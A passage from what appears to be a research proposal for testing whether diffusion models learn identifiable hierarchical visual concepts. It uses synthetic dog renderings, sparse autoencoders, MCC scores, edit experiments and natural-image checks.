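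Other versions would each break one condition. In one, the ears could change gradually from pointed to floppy, which would fill the gap between forms. In another, one head type could exclude one ear form. In a third, the dogs could appear anywhere in the frame, so that every detail could affect almost any patch. In a fourth, breed could affect the tail directly as well as through coat type, which would create a triangle among the three.

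The part-to-whole theory of Kong, Xie and colleagues has to be tested on separate data, because no hierarchy with two levels of visual concepts can meet its conditions. A hierarchy with one level could be used, with captions that make some combinations of continuous parts more likely than others. Versions of the data that break the conditions would use too few different captions, or always give two parts the same captions.

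For each version, researchers would train at least ten U-Nets and ten transformers from different random starts. The arrow experiment by Sethi and colleagues had only three runs, so it could easily have shown three successes or three failures. The models in that study had about 22 million parameters, so training this many should be manageable. The researchers should also check how often each model generates each combination of details, since the theorems apply only to a model that fits the data.

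The researchers would then use sparse autoencoders to look for features at several layers and noise levels. To keep their hopes from influencing their choices, they would fix all settings before seeing the true concepts, match features to concepts on half of the images, and compute the scores on the other half.

It is better to compute the MCC separately for each ear form, because a feature's correlation with a single code for all three depends on how the forms are numbered. For example, a feature that is active exactly when a dog has floppy ears identifies that form perfectly. But if the three forms are equally common and coded 0, 1 and 2, its correlation with the code is 0.87 when "floppy" is 2 and zero when it is 1. Head type can't be determined with certainty from any picture. The best guess from the three head details is right 91% of the time, so a feature for head type should be judged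 against that figure instead of 100%.

The search for links must not be given the number of causes or align the features with the ground truth. Its error would be the number of missing links plus the number of extra ones. A wrong direction shouldn't count as an error, because the graph has no colliders and so the images can't show which way any arrow points.

To test edits, one would strengthen the feature for floppy ears in many generated pictures and use a classifier trained on rendered dogs to identify the other details. When the renderer makes the ears floppy and changes nothing else, 33% of the dogs have the muzzle that usually goes with floppy ears. Among ordinary pictures with floppy ears, the figure is 66%, because floppy ears are a sign of a certain head type. An edit that gives 33% therefore changes only the ears, while one that gives 66% also changes the traits that usually accompany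 them.

Even an edit that gives 33% wouldn't show that the network found the causal direction, because a simulator in which the ears cause the head type could produce exactly the same pictures. In that simulator, setting the ears to floppy would give 66%.

The researchers would repeat the measurements with three controls: networks with random weights, random edits of the same size, and models trained with noise that makes all frequencies fade together. To separate a concept's size from its level, they would render some dogs with huge ears and small coat patterns, and others with small ears and large coat patterns.

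### What the three hypotheses predict

The experiment could distinguish three hypotheses. Features might correspond to single concepts, as the theorems imply. The network might contain the concepts but mix them across features. Or the noise levels might only sort patterns from broad to fine, with no separate representation of head type or breed.

| Measurement | Identified concepts | Present but mixed | Coarse-to-fine order only |
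|---|---|---|---|
| MCC for the forms of details | close to 1 | well below 1 | close to that of a random network |
| R-squared, or accuracy for discrete concepts, from all features together | close to the best possible | close to the best possible | no better than from a blurred image |
| Agreement between runs | features match one to one | features match only after remixing | broad patterns match, concepts don't |
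| Links between features | few missing or extra | many extra | follow size and position |
| Muzzle after editing the ears | 33%, as in the renderer | varies between runs, often above 33% | similar to random edits |
| Order of concepts when detail sizes are swapped | stays the same | not determined | reverses |
| Order of concepts when all frequencies fade together | stays the same | not determined | disappears |
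| Effect of breaking a condition | affected concepts become harder to recover | little change | little change |

The hypotheses could hold at one level and fail at another. For example, a network might have separate features for ears and muzzle but mix head type with coat type. Scores should therefore be reported for each level as well as on average.

The versions with broken conditions show whether a theorem explains a good result. If the MCC stays near 1 in all of them, the network must have found the right concepts for some other reason, such as its architecture. If the MCC is low even when every condition holds and the fit is nearly perfect, ordinary training or the sparse autoencoder must be failing to do what the theorem requires. Applying the same extraction to a model trained with an explicit limit on connections could help tell these two causes apart.

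### Tests on natural images

No complete list of true concepts exists for photographs, but some tests are possible without one. The light tunnel is a good starting point because it produces real images with known settings. One could train a diffusion model on its 60,000 photographs and look for features that each follow one colour or one polarizer angle. The method by Buchholz and others failed because of camera noise, so the result would also show whether a network trained to remove noise does better.

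Pairs of photographs that differ in one known respect would bring the test closer to ordinary images. A groomer could photograph dogs before and after dyeing their fur, with the camera and lights fixed. If features correspond to concepts, the fur features should change while those for ears and breed stay the same. Pairs taken without dyeing would show how much features change because the dog moved. This would test whether features are separate without assuming a complete hierarchy.

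People can also label a few concepts in a photo collection and keep the labels hidden until the features are final. A low MCC would be hard to interpret, because annotators might, for example, divide dogs into types differently from the process that produced the pictures. A high MCC on new photographs from another source would be more convincing, especially if random networks scored low.

Comparing features across separately trained generators needs no labels. The generators could share a mistake, so this test is better for rejecting the claim than for confirming it.
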